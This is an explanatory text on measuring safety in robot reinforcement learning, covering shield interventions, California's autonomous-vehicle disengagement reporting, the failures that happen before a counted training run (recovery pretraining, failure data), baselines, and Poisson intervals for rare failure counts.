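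Training took place in simulation on four Safety Gym tasks, with ten random seeds and 2 million steps per run. The shielded agents had no violations in the two tasks that required the robot to reach a goal. Projection greatly reduced failsafe interventions and slightly lowered the return. Replacement helped less because its random search often failed to find a safe action.

In the other two tasks, the robot had to press the correct button. The shielded agents still incurred costs there because Thumm and colleagues had not designed the shield to prevent wrong button presses. A button could become the wrong one at the moment of contact, so even a stopped robot could break the rule against wrong presses. The shield prevented all other collisions.

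They also simulated a six-joint arm reaching for targets near a moving person, with five seeds and 1 million steps per run. With the basic shield, failsafe interventions occurred in up to 7.5% of steps early in training and settled at 2.5%. The two proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25%, or from 10 interventions to about 1 in a full 400-step episode. The constrained RL method did not learn a policy that both performed well and reduced interventions.

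The shield is supposed to prevent every collision whether the intervention rate is 2.5% or 0.25%, so the lower rate with proactive replacement or projection does not mean the arm was ten times safer. The intervention rate mainly measures lost performance, since each stop interrupts the task and the robot needs time to start moving again. Thumm and colleagues add that sudden braking can strain the hardware and make people nearby uncomfortable, so fewer stops may also reduce wear.

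The safety claim depends on the shield's assumptions, including the limits on how people and obstacles can move. In Safety Gym, the shield also received the exact positions of the obstacles, which the policy did not. A real robot would have to get these positions from sensors, and it could hit an obstacle the sensors missed without the shield intervening. Thumm and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real Schunk arm and showed the results in a video, but all the interventions they counted during training happened in simulation.

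Replacement and projection also override the policy's actions, but the count of failsafe interventions excludes these changes. The tenfold reduction therefore shows that the robot stopped less often. To find out whether the policy proposed fewer dangerous actions, researchers would also need to count the replaced and projected actions.

Treating a low intervention count as the goal can harm task performance. In one of the button tasks, a penalty of 0.01 per use of the shield did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid the shield above all else, and its task performance collapsed.

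### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars are a much larger example of intervention counts that were difficult to compare. From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report *disengagements*, in which the autonomous mode switches off and, in most cases, a safety driver takes control. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), vehicles with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to the end of November 2025.

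The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns in the same release that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports left out tests on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as driving under a commercial deployment permit. A company could therefore have many of its failures on a private track and report few disengagements on public roads.

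Official descriptions of a disengagement also differ. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition, which covered failures of the technology and cases in which safety required the driver to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Taking over to park at the end of a shift would count as a disengagement only under the second description.

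A company that told its drivers to take over early would report more disengagements than one that told them to wait, even if both used the same software. The DMV concluded that the reports did not provide meaningful safety insights. It wanted data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and companies no longer have to file disengagement reports. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) notes that some provisions took effect immediately and others will follow over several months. Companies must now report:

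- system failures that lead a test driver to take over
- driverless vehicles that become stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to drive or retrieve them
- hard braking during testing
- crashes and miles driven

Under the hard-braking rule, companies must report an event if a vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The software can detect this without a driver's explanation. When a vehicle gets stuck, companies must record how many minutes it was stopped and whether it blocked emergency services.

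Companies had an interest in ending disengagement reports, and the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the industry collectively opposed expanding them. Their criticism of the measure is still convincing, but the new rules could leave out important cases. If the software misjudges a cyclist without any obvious malfunction and the driver takes over to prevent a crash, the case could go unrecorded, depending on how the company interprets the definition of a system failure. For a robot in training, it would be better to record every intervention and the reason for it.

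### A usable record of interventions

Each intervention needs a few pieces of information that a single rate leaves out:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Count | Each separate takeover, with a rule for when two short ones count as one |
| Duration | Steps under outside control, and minutes if the robot stops |
| Trigger | The reason, with a sensor reading where possible |
| Initiator | A person, a monitor, a filter or a recovery policy |
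| Operator rule | The written instruction for when to take over |

It matters who or what starts an intervention because "no interventions" often means only that no person helped. Javed and colleagues' joystick robot learned without human intervention, but its software could still release a motor. A California bill on self-driving vehicles, available on LegiScan, proposed recording whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement. A robotics laboratory could use a similar list.

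Here is an invented training run of 10,000 steps:

| Trigger | Initiator | Count | Duration |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Teaching | Operator | 24 | 1,200 steps |
| Force close to limit | Operator | 10 | 100 steps |
| Force above limit | Monitor, by emergency stop | 3 | 9 minutes |
| Joint speed too high | Action filter | 220 | 220 steps |
| End of episode | Technician, by manual reset | 100 | 50 minutes |

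The operator controls 1,300 steps, so the usual intervention rate is 13%. Teaching accounts for 12 percentage points of this and danger for one. If the operator halved the time spent teaching, the rate would fall to 7% without any change in the number of dangerous situations. The three emergency stops and the 220 filtered commands do not affect the rate.

The rule for when an operator takes over should be specific enough for another person to follow. "Take over if the force exceeds 20 N or the connector tilts by more than 10°" can be checked against the sensor log, unlike "take over if the robot looks unsafe", which depends on how cautious the operator is. Operators will still react at different speeds and make exceptions, so when a study compares two methods, the same people should supervise both. Preferably, they should not know which method is running, because an operator who expects the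 new method to be safer may wait longer before taking over.

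## Failures outside the reported training run

Even a complete record of a training run leaves out what the robot did before and after the run. Suppose an arm collides 10 times while learning a task, but an operator drove it into obstacles 40 times the week before to collect examples for a safety critic. A report of 10 collisions is correct for the training run, but the arm had 50 collisions in total. A study's *accounting boundary* separates the failures it counts from those it leaves out.

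A study cannot count every fall in a robot's history, so it has to choose which failures to include. But methods need different amounts of preparation. A standard RL algorithm that starts from scratch has most of its failures during the training run, whereas a method with a recovery policy may have many of them earlier. If a study counts only failures during the training run, the method with the recovery policy may look safer partly because of when its failures happened.

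### Preparation, tuning and testing

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, trained recovery policies for simulated legged robots before they began counting falls. Shithil and Liu prepared theirs from recordings of a person steering the physical arm. Other work before and after a training run can also cause failures:

| Activity | Possible failures | Physical or simulated |
|---|---|---|
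| Training a recovery policy | Falls and collisions while the policy learns to prevent them | Simulated for Daneshmand and colleagues, physical for Shithil and Liu |
| Collecting failure examples for a safety critic | Deliberate or accidental violations | Either |
| Recording demonstrations | Drops and collisions in failed attempts | Usually physical for tasks learned on hardware |
| Tuning hyperparameters | Anything that can go wrong in a training run, for every setting tried | Simulated if a good simulator exists, otherwise physical |
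| Aborted runs | Sometimes the most serious failures | Either, but only physical runs cause damage |
| Final evaluation | Failures of the final policy | Physical in most hardware studies |

Papers usually report only the number of successful demonstrations, which makes demonstrations look harmless. Shithil and Liu, for example, started their task policy from 50 successful demonstrations. If an operator succeeds in four attempts out of five, recording 50 successes takes about 63 attempts, and some of the 13 failures may have bent a pin.

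Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose, such as the size of each policy update. On a physical robot, each value they try needs its own training run, with its own failures. Daneshmand and colleagues could compare five values of one hyperparameter, with ten seeds each, because their robots were simulated.

Leaving out aborted runs is riskier, because researchers may abort a run because something broke. If an arm cracks its gripper in the first hour and the laboratory repairs it and starts again, a paper that reports only completed runs will omit the worst failure.

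The final policy can also fail during evaluation. Shithil and Liu tested each final policy in 50 attempts on the physical arm but counted unsafe events only during the training sessions.

### SafeExplorer's recovery policy

SafeExplorer is a modified version of PPO for robots that have a recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues tested it in simulation on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot.

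The designer defines a safe region around the robot's normal upright pose, based on the height and tilt of its body. The main policy controls the robot inside this region. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it back. The region starts small and grows during training, so the main policy gets more freedom.

PPO's update assumes that the policy being updated chose the actions in its data. The recovery policy chose some of them, so SafeExplorer leaves those steps out of the main policy's PPO update, although their consequences still affect the return. An additional term trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded.

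The recovery policy itself comes from an earlier training run with SAC, in which the robot earns reward for staying upright instead of for running or walking. Daneshmand and colleagues counted the falls in that run too, so readers can move the accounting boundary themselves. The table shows the average number of falls per training run over ten seeds, and how many times more falls PPO caused:

| Robot (simulation) | PPO falls | SafeExplorer falls | Recovery pretraining falls | Reduction, training run only | Reduction with pretraining |
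|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 168 | 255× | 21.3× |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43× | 2.0× |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21× | 2.8× |

SafeExplorer causes fewer falls than PPO on all three robots even when falls during pretraining are counted. On Ant, however, counting them reduces the advantage from a factor of 43 to a factor of 2, because training the recovery policy caused about 20 times as many falls as the run in which it was supposed to protect the robot.

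Counting failures during pretraining can also change how methods rank. On Ant, CPO, which has no recovery policy, averaged 838 falls, about as many as SafeExplorer had after pretraining. With pretraining included, SafeExplorer's total is 18,589, or 22 times CPO's, although SafeExplorer's policies earned more than twice the reward.

These pretraining counts include only falls up to the saved version of the recovery policy that Daneshmand and colleagues used, but pretraining continued after that point. Counting to the end gives 199, 21,425 and 5,798 falls, and the reductions become factors of 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6. On hardware, the later falls would have happened whether or not anyone used the later versions, so the full count is more appropriate.

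The HalfCheetah figure of 168 falls may also not match the main experiment's definition of a fall. It comes from an older version of the training program, which ended episodes under a rule that the researchers no longer have.

None of these totals include falls during evaluation. In separate tests with the recovery policy switched off, Go1 policies trained with SafeExplorer fell 912 times on average, compared with 1,113 for PPO. The 912 falls exceed the 830 in the main training runs, though the tested SafeExplorer policies came from another batch of runs with a slightly smaller safe region. Daneshmand and colleagues intend the recovery policy to remain active after training, so a laboratory that follows their approach might skip this test and not know whether the robot can walk safely without the recovery policy.

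### Sharing the cost between runs

A recovery policy can protect more than one training run. Let $B$ be the number of falls in a baseline run, $M$ the number in a run with the new method, and $P$ the number during pretraining. If $n$ runs use the same recovery policy, they cause $nM+P$ falls in total, while $n$ baseline runs cause $nB$. The reduction is

$$R(n)=\frac{nB}{nM+P}=\frac{B}{M+P/n}.$$

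For Go1 with $n=40$, each run's share of the pretraining falls is $5{,}469/40\approx137$, so the reduction is $17{,}458/(830+137)\approx18$. In the table below, the columns for 5 and 10 runs are calculated with the formula, and Daneshmand and colleagues report the other columns.

| Robot (simulation) | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 40 runs | Pretraining excluded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 21.3× | 80× | 121× | 200× | 255× |
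| Ant | 2.0× | 8.5× | 14× | 29× | 43× |
| Go1 | 2.8× | 9.1× | 13× | 18× | 21× |

As $n$ grows, $R(n)$ approaches $B/M$, the reduction calculated without pretraining. It reaches half that value after $P/M$ runs, which is about 7 for Go1, 11 for HalfCheetah and 21 for Ant.

Daneshmand and colleagues count 40 runs with a recovery policy in their study, so 40 is a fair divisor when accounting for the failures in that research. However, researchers repeat runs with different seeds and methods to compare algorithms, while someone who wants one robot to walk may need only one successful run. In that case, $n$ is 1 and failures on Ant fall by a factor of 2.0. A company that teaches the same model of robot 40 different tasks has a much better reason to divide by 40.

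Sharing is also fair only if the recovery policy works in every run that shares it. A heavier payload, worn feet, or a different rule for when it takes over could make it less reliable. On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2d, Daneshmand and colleagues used a recovery policy that prevented 97% of falls in a preliminary test. It reduced training falls by a factor of 3.9 with a well-fitted takeover rule, but by only 7% to 13% with a poorly fitted one, which often failed to trigger.

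If a laboratory trains several recovery policies and keeps the best, $P$ should include the falls of those it rejected. Candidates can differ widely. In a simulated cart-and-pole task in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), training with one pretrained safety policy produced no mistakes in three seeds, while training with the worst produced more than 25. On hardware, a laboratory might have to train with both to find out which was safer.

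When several methods use the same recovery policy, each method's total should include the same share of the failures that occurred while training that policy. This leaves the difference between two methods unchanged but makes their ratio smaller. For example, two methods with 10 and 50 falls differ by a factor of five, but adding 100 pretraining falls to each reduces the factor to about 1.4.

### Moving failures to simulation or a rig

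Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate falls during pretraining. They argue that it moves these falls "into a phase where failures are cheap and controlled", either in a simulator or, for a physical robot, in a controlled rig.

This is convincing if the recovery policy learns in simulation and then works on the physical robot. In that case $P$ contains no physical falls, and a laboratory concerned about damage can reasonably leave $P$ out. The laboratory should still report the simulated falls separately, because they show how much practice the recovery policy needed.

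The argument is weaker if the recovery policy transfers badly. On Walker2d, recovery policies that caught only 72% and 58% of falls in the preliminary test led to about three times as many training falls as PPO without a recovery policy. These results come from simulation, but they suggest a bad recovery policy can put the robot in more danger than having none.

Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend testing a recovery policy before training the task. Their test starts from 200 states in which the robot is about to fall, and without help it falls in 88% to 97% of them. On hardware, the test itself would cause falls. A policy that recovers from 97% of these states would let the robot fall about 6 times in 200 attempts, and one that recovers from 72% would let it fall 56 times.

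*Recova* (2026) is a partial example of moving failures to simulation, although its policies learn by imitation instead of RL. The system collects failures and recoveries in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace, before continuing on physical robots. On one task, the rate of human intervention fell to 0% over four rounds of data collection, but it started at 87.5%, so practice in the twin evidently did not remove the need for help at the start.

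Some recovery policies may have to learn on hardware because the simulator reproduces the relevant contacts poorly. In simulation, the Go1 recovery policy trained for 5 million steps at 100 steps a second, or about 14 hours of motion, with 5,469 falls. A physical robot that needed as much practice could fall about once every nine seconds.

Each episode lasted at most 250 steps, so the robot also needed at least 20,000 resets. At each reset, the simulator gave the robot random joint positions and tilted its body by up to 18° in roll and pitch. On hardware, a person or a machine would have to do this. Ha and colleagues, who did far fewer resets, needed roughly 12 seconds for each. At that rate, 20,000 resets would take about 67 hours.

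A rig could make each fall less harmful. The elastic ropes that Hu and colleagues used to hold their humanoid are one example. To include this in the formula, let $k$ be the harm of a fall in the rig relative to an ordinary fall:

$$R=\frac{B}{M+kP/n}.$$

For a single run, the reduction reaches tenfold when $k$ is about 0.17 on Go1 and 0.16 on Ant, so a fall in the rig would have to do less than about a sixth of the harm of an ordinary fall. Good ropes might reduce the harm that much, but someone would need to measure it, for example from peak forces or repairs. The ropes also affect the robot's motion, so a recovery policy trained with them may work less well without them.

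The comparison should also let the PPO baseline use the rig. If the whole experiment can take place there, the factor $k$ applies to $B$, $M$ and $P$ alike and cancels out, leaving the original reduction. Applying $k$ only to the pretraining falls makes sense if the robot can practise recovery in the rig but has to learn the task outside it. That is plausible for a robot that learns to stand up in one place and then to cross a room, but less plausible for walking in general, since the humanoid of Hu and colleagues learned to walk in its ropes.

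Similarly, if the recovery policy learns in a simulator, a fair baseline might be a task policy that also starts training there.

### Failure data for safety critics

A safety critic must be trained on examples of dangerous situations before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues proposed collecting these examples in advance so that the task policy would cause fewer uncontrolled violations. They suggested using human-supervised demonstrations or the robot's experience on other tasks.

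Both sources of violation data can reduce harm, because a supervised operator can press the arm against an obstacle slowly, and reusing data from an earlier task causes no new violations. The violations from both sources still belong in the record, as do the 649 violating steps in the surgical robot's pretraining data. If the data come from earlier tasks, the sharing formula can divide the violations among the runs that use the data.

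In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused failures on a physical Franka arm. The arm had to push an object around a wall without touching the wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and kick a ball towards a target without letting it leave the playing area. Their system pairs a recovery policy with a safety critic that predicts failures only a few steps ahead. Over training runs of 50 episodes, it had an average of 73.1% fewer failures needing human help across the three tasks than a baseline without these safeguards.

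Before the counted runs, an operator spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording successes, recoveries and failures. To record failures, the operator steered the arm into situations it would probably reach on its own. Li and colleagues collected 40 to 80 trajectories, but their paper does not make clear whether this is the number for each type or the total. If it is the total and the types were split evenly, 13 to 27 trajectories were failures. If it is the number for each type, the operator may have caused more failures than there were episodes in the training run.

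In a hypothetical comparison, the baseline has 40 failures in a training run and the safer method has 11, a reduction of about 73%. If the safer method also needed 30 deliberate failures outside that run to collect data, its total is 41, one more than the baseline. If ten runs use the same failure data, the safer method averages 14 failures per run, well below the baseline's 40.

The deliberate failures on the Franka arm were probably mild. In the wall task, the researchers treated the object as fragile and counted any collision with the wall as damage. When the ball left the playing area, someone had to fetch it. A laboratory that trains an arm to handle real glass could likewise use plastic substitutes for the failure examples, as long as the arm moves them in a similar way.

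Li and colleagues also tested the method in simulation, where they made failures more common by adding noise to a pretrained policy's actions. They collected between 20,000 and 200,000 steps of failure data for each task, equal to 2% to 20% of the million steps in the run whose failures they counted. The reported average reduction of 43.6% in failure episodes does not include this data. Because these failures were simulated, they used computing time but did not damage a robot.

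### What SEVI needs before its counted sessions

Shithil and Liu's method, SEVI, also depends on data from before its three-hour training sessions. For the physical USB task, they describe these sets:

| Data | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| Recovery trajectories | 200 | Training the recovery policy |
| Validation attempts | 50 successes, 50 failures | Setting the thresholds at which the recovery policy takes over |
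| Trajectories from one failure region | 200, plus 50 for testing | Checking whether the safety critic becomes less uncertain with more data |
| Task demonstrations | 50 successes | Starting the task policy |

A person recorded the recovery trajectories by steering the arm from near-failure states back to safer ones. Shithil and Liu chose this approach because exploration near failure could cause damage or require human help. A recovery trajectory may contain no unsafe event, so counting all 200 as failures would be wrong.

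The 50 failed validation attempts are different because each one ended in failure. Shithil and Liu do not say how these failures happened or whether they damaged anything. They also do not say whether the sets in the table overlap, so adding their totals could count some trajectories twice.

Counting the 50 failures could roughly halve SEVI's reported safety advantage over SERL, a baseline with no safety critic. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per training session, compared with 56 for SERL. If each failed validation attempt contained one unsafe event, spreading these events evenly across SEVI's three sessions would add about 17 to each. SEVI's average would rise to about 32, and its advantage would shrink from 3.7 times to 1.8. The advantage could be larger than this if the failures were harmless, or smaller if collecting the other data also caused unsafe events.

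The boundary of the reported training run has less effect on Shithil and Liu's comparison with another recovery-based method, which used a simpler safety critic. Both methods used the same recovery policy, and their critics learned from comparable safety labels. Because the two methods shared most of their preparation, the difference in unsafe events during training is better evidence about the critics.

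## Baselines, repeated runs and rare events on hardware

SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session on the real USB task. That would be an improvement if ordinary training caused 56 events under the same conditions, but not if it caused 10. An easy task, a high force limit or a cautious operator can also produce a low count. To rule out these explanations, researchers train a baseline on the same robot and task and count its events by the same rules.

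### The cost of an unsafe baseline

The most informative baseline is often the one most likely to break the robot. Shithil and Liu trained six methods on the real arm for three sessions each, which took 54 hours. Their average counts imply about 672 unsafe events in total, including about 45 with SEVI and about 168 with SERL, which has no safeguard. An arm can survive many hard contacts with a connector, but the equivalent experiment on a full-size humanoid could involve hundreds of falls, any of which might disable it.

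Researchers who want to avoid this expense can use a cheaper comparison, but each of the alternatives answers a narrower question.

One option is to run the unsafe method only in simulation. Shithil and Liu tested the same six methods on a real arm and on two simulated tasks, plucking a block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, which gives some idea of how far to trust simulated comparisons. SEVI had the fewest unsafe events on both simulated tasks and on the real arm. Compared with a baseline that used a simpler safety critic, it had 30% and 13% fewer events in simulation and 57% fewer on the real arm. The simulated results therefore matched the real ones on which method was safest, but understated its advantage over this baseline.

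The other methods ranked differently in simulation and on hardware. SAC with a penalty for violations had slightly more unsafe events than SERL on the simulated block task (281 versus 270) but a third fewer on hardware (37 versus 56). The hardware task was also different, so the simulator may not explain the change.

Researchers can also compare the learning robot with the controller it had before training. This controller is usually safe to run, and the comparison shows whether learning added danger, but not whether a different learning algorithm would have added less.

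Researchers can also run the unsafe method on hardware but stop it early. SERL averaged 18.7 unsafe events per hour, so at a steady rate it would have reached ten events in about 32 minutes. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For ten independent events in 32 minutes, the interval is about 9 to 32 per hour. For SEVI's 45 events in nine hours, it is 3.6 to 6.7 per hour. Ten unsafe events, instead of 168, might therefore have been enough to show that SERL was more dangerous than SEVI.

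Researchers have to compare a capped baseline run with the same early period of the other method's training. They also have to set the cap beforehand, because stopping the baseline after a cluster of failures would exaggerate its failure rate. The run may end before the baseline learns the task, so it provides little information about how many failures occur while training a finished policy.

The most direct test of a safeguard is to switch it off and leave the rest of the method unchanged. In Shithil and Liu's study, SERL is the version without the safeguard, because SEVI uses SERL's learning algorithm and changes only which actions the arm carries out. This comparison does not show whether a simpler safeguard would have worked as well. It also requires the dangerous run that researchers wanted to avoid, unless they cap it.

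### A race car compared with its starting policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) used the robot's earlier controller as the baseline on hardware. They trained a remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car started from a cautious policy, called the prior policy, that was trained in a simulator.

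Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost in each episode. Before each action, it adds an estimate of the cost that would follow if the car took the action and then switched to the prior policy. The learning policy keeps control only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^{t}Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $Q$ is the estimated cost still to come and $d$ is the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has already used 4, ignoring discounting. An action with an estimated future cost of 5 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 7 triggers the prior policy. To make the estimate pessimistic, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict the car's motion and raises the estimated cost where their predictions disagree.

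Wendl and colleagues repeated the hardware training with five random seeds. The final policies earned about twice the reward of the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is good evidence that SOOPER can improve a cautious policy on a real car without exceeding its cost limit. But the hardware experiment did not include another learning method, so it does not show that SOOPER is safer than the alternatives.

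Those comparisons took place in simulation, on five tasks with five seeds each. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard algorithms for constrained problems. All four methods started from the same prior policy. Only SOOPER kept its largest cost during training within the limit on every task.

One simulated task used a version of the race car. The prior policy was trained in a simple model that ignored the interaction between tyres and ground, and training then continued in a model that included it. This imitates the move to hardware better than using one simulator throughout, but it cannot reproduce every difference. The real car also had delays in its motors and in the motion-capture system that tracked it.

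The appendix describes a second hardware experiment, again with five seeds, in which the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. The results again show only that SOOPER improves on its starting policy, as they include no competing method on the car. Hitting a tyre with a small car probably does much less damage than dropping a humanoid, so a short, capped run of CRPO seems feasible here and would have provided the missing comparison.

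When the car is inside an obstacle's radius, the published cost is the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the permitted area adds 1 per step. Several gentle touches can therefore produce a lower cost than one fast crash. This is a sensible way to include severity, but readers can't tell from a cost below the limit how many times the car hit something.

The hardware plots show the mean and standard error across the five seeds. The standard error describes uncertainty about the mean. With five runs, it is less than half the standard deviation, which describes how much the runs differ. Suppose five runs have episode costs of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 17, and the limit is 10. The mean is 5 and the standard error is 3, so the plotted band runs from 2 to 8, entirely below the limit, even though one run exceeded it.

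### Three sessions per method on the USB task

Shithil and Liu made the hardware comparison that the race-car experiment lacks. In the table, unsafe events are entries into forbidden regions and excessive forces, with each continuous failure counted once. Success rates come from 50 attempts after each session. The ± values are standard deviations across the three sessions.

| Method (hardware) | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
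|---|---:|---:|
| SERL | 56 ± 7 | 0.71 ± 0.03 |
| SAC | 49 ± 4 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |
| SAC with violation penalty | 37 ± 6 | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| SQRL-style recovery | 35 ± 3 | 0.68 ± 0.04 |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 32 ± 5 | 0.66 ± 0.04 |
| SEVI | 15 ± 4 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |

The SQRL-style baseline is the recovery-based method with the simpler safety critic, which estimates only risk. SEVI's critic also estimates the uncertainty in its risk estimate, so the recovery policy can replace an action with low estimated risk when the critic's training data included too little similar data.

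Multiplying the rounded averages by three sessions gives about 45 unsafe events in total for SEVI and about 105 for the SQRL-style baseline. Each method trained for nine hours, so the ratio of their hourly rates is 45/105, or 0.43.

An interval for this ratio requires an assumption about how counts vary by chance. The usual starting point is the *Poisson distribution*, which applies when events are independent and every session of a method has the same expected total. The rate may fall as the robot learns, provided it falls in the same way each time. Under this assumption, an approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

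$$\ln\frac{45}{105}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{45}+\frac{1}{105}}=-0.847\pm0.349 .$$

Converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 0.30 to 0.61, so SEVI's rate of unsafe events was probably 39% to 70% lower than the SQRL-style baseline's.

The variation between sessions supports this conclusion. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so the standard deviation should be about 5.9 for a method averaging 35 events and about 3.9 for one averaging 15. The observed standard deviations were 3 and 4. Across all six methods, the variance averaged about 0.7 times the mean, so there is no sign that the sessions varied more than a Poisson model predicts, although three sessions per method are too few to rule out such extra variation.

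The published means and standard deviations also limit what the counts in individual sessions could have been, because three numbers with a small standard deviation must all be close to their mean. Even allowing for rounding, no SEVI session can have had more than 21 unsafe events and no SQRL-style session can have had fewer than 30, so every SEVI session had fewer than any SQRL-style session. If the two methods were equally safe, the chance of SEVI having the three lowest counts out of six would be 1 in 20. That is the strongest evidence three sessions per method can provide without an assumption about the distribution of counts.

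SEVI without the uncertainty estimate had about 96 unsafe events, and the SQRL-style baseline had 105. The rate ratio is 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.21, so this experiment does not show which was safer. Most of SEVI's advantage appears to come from taking over when the critic's estimate is uncertain.

That conclusion depends partly on the thresholds. Shithil and Liu chose SEVI's risk and uncertainty thresholds as a pair. Removing the uncertainty check without changing the risk threshold will make the recovery policy take over less often. A lower risk threshold might recover some of the lost safety. When Shithil and Liu changed both thresholds by 20%, the success rate changed by less than 5%, but they do not report the effect on unsafe events.

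Two methods trained for the same number of hours can differ in exposure, because one may make more attempts per hour. In one representative session near the end of training, an attempt took 7.6 seconds with SEVI and 11.4 seconds with the SQRL-style baseline, so SEVI was making 1.5 times as many attempts per hour. If the same was true throughout training, comparing the methods per attempt rather than per hour would favour SEVI even more.

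SEVI's final success rate was also 15 percentage points higher than that of the SQRL-style baseline, so its low count did not come from the arm avoiding the task. Treating the 150 test attempts per method as independent gives an interval of roughly 5 to 25 points for this difference.

The variation between sessions leaves out some sources of uncertainty, because Shithil and Liu used the same demonstrations, recovery policy, critic configuration and thresholds in all three. Another laboratory would have to record its own recoveries and train its own recovery policy, and the result might be better or worse. The interval from 0.30 to 0.61 covers only repeated training with these components on this arm.

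It also covers only one arrangement of the workspace. In separate hardware tests, SEVI's critic correctly flagged 82% of unsafe trajectories and the SQRL-style critic flagged 58%. When the researchers added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, these rates fell to 57% and 51%. SEVI still had far fewer false alarms, but its lead in detecting unsafe trajectories shrank from 24 percentage points to 6. Its advantage in reducing unsafe events during training might therefore be smaller in a workspace that keeps changing.

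### Fewer than five falls in 115 minutes

The USB arm produced enough unsafe events for a useful comparison in a few hours. Falls are often much rarer, and a few falls give only a very imprecise estimate of the underlying rate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a real four-legged robot with a recovery policy and reported fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time.

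If the robot fell four times in 1.92 hours of training, its rate was 2.1 falls per hour. The exact 95% Poisson interval for four events is 1.09 to 10.24, or 0.6 to 5.3 falls per hour. The lower end would mean about one fall every two hours, and the upper end one every 11 minutes. A laboratory might accept the lower rate but need someone beside the robot at the higher one.

A run with no falls does not show that the rate is zero. If falls occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

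$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda\approx\frac{3}{T}.$$

If a robot trains for three hours without a fall, the upper limit on its fall rate is about one fall per hour. To lower that limit to one fall per ten hours, the robot would have to train for 30 hours without falling.

Comparing two methods is even harder. Suppose two robots each train for three hours, and one falls five times while the other never falls. If the methods were equally safe, each fall would be as likely to happen to one robot as to the other. The probability of all five happening to the same robot would be $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6%, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. With six falls to none, the probability is about 3%. A method that never fails therefore differs significantly from a baseline only if the baseline fails at least six times in the same amount of training, which is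 a strong reason to include an unsafe baseline.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. If one method causes one fall per hour and another causes two, researchers would need about 25 hours of training with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is another reason to count tilt breaches alongside falls.

### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but one cause can produce many failures. A walking robot may learn a bad habit and fall repeatedly until the algorithm corrects it, or it may slip whenever it turns because a foot is worn. Four falls with one cause provide less information than four falls with separate causes, because another training run might avoid the problem entirely.

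Suppose method A has 2, 3 and 40 unsafe events in its three runs, and method B has 34, 35 and 36. The totals are 45 and 105, the same as for SEVI and the SQRL-style baseline, so a Poisson calculation based only on the totals would give the same interval, from 0.30 to 0.61. But method A's last run was worse than any of method B's, and three more runs could easily reverse the ranking. The runs are the independent units here, so the 45 events do not count as 45 separate pieces of evidence.

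One way to allow for clustering is to estimate how many times larger the variance between runs is than the mean. If this factor is $\phi$, the interval for a rate ratio based on totals $x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes approximately

$$\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2}\pm1.96\sqrt{\phi\left(\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}\right)} .$$

The Poisson assumption sets $\phi$ to 1. With $\phi=4$, the interval for SEVI's ratio would widen to 0.21–0.86. It would include 1, meaning no difference, only if $\phi$ were about 6 or more. Three runs are too few to estimate $\phi$ well, so these calculations are more useful for testing how fragile a conclusion is than for correcting it.

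Counts can also vary less than the Poisson distribution predicts, in which case a Poisson interval is too wide. On the simulated block task, SEVI averaged 154 unsafe events across five runs with a standard deviation of 3, whereas independent events would give a standard deviation of about 12.

The opposite problem can be large in simulated locomotion. In ten HalfCheetah runs by Daneshmand and colleagues, a baseline based on Recovery RL averaged 2,852 falls with a standard deviation of 4,883, so the variance was more than 8,000 times the mean. If falls were independent, the standard deviation would be about 53.

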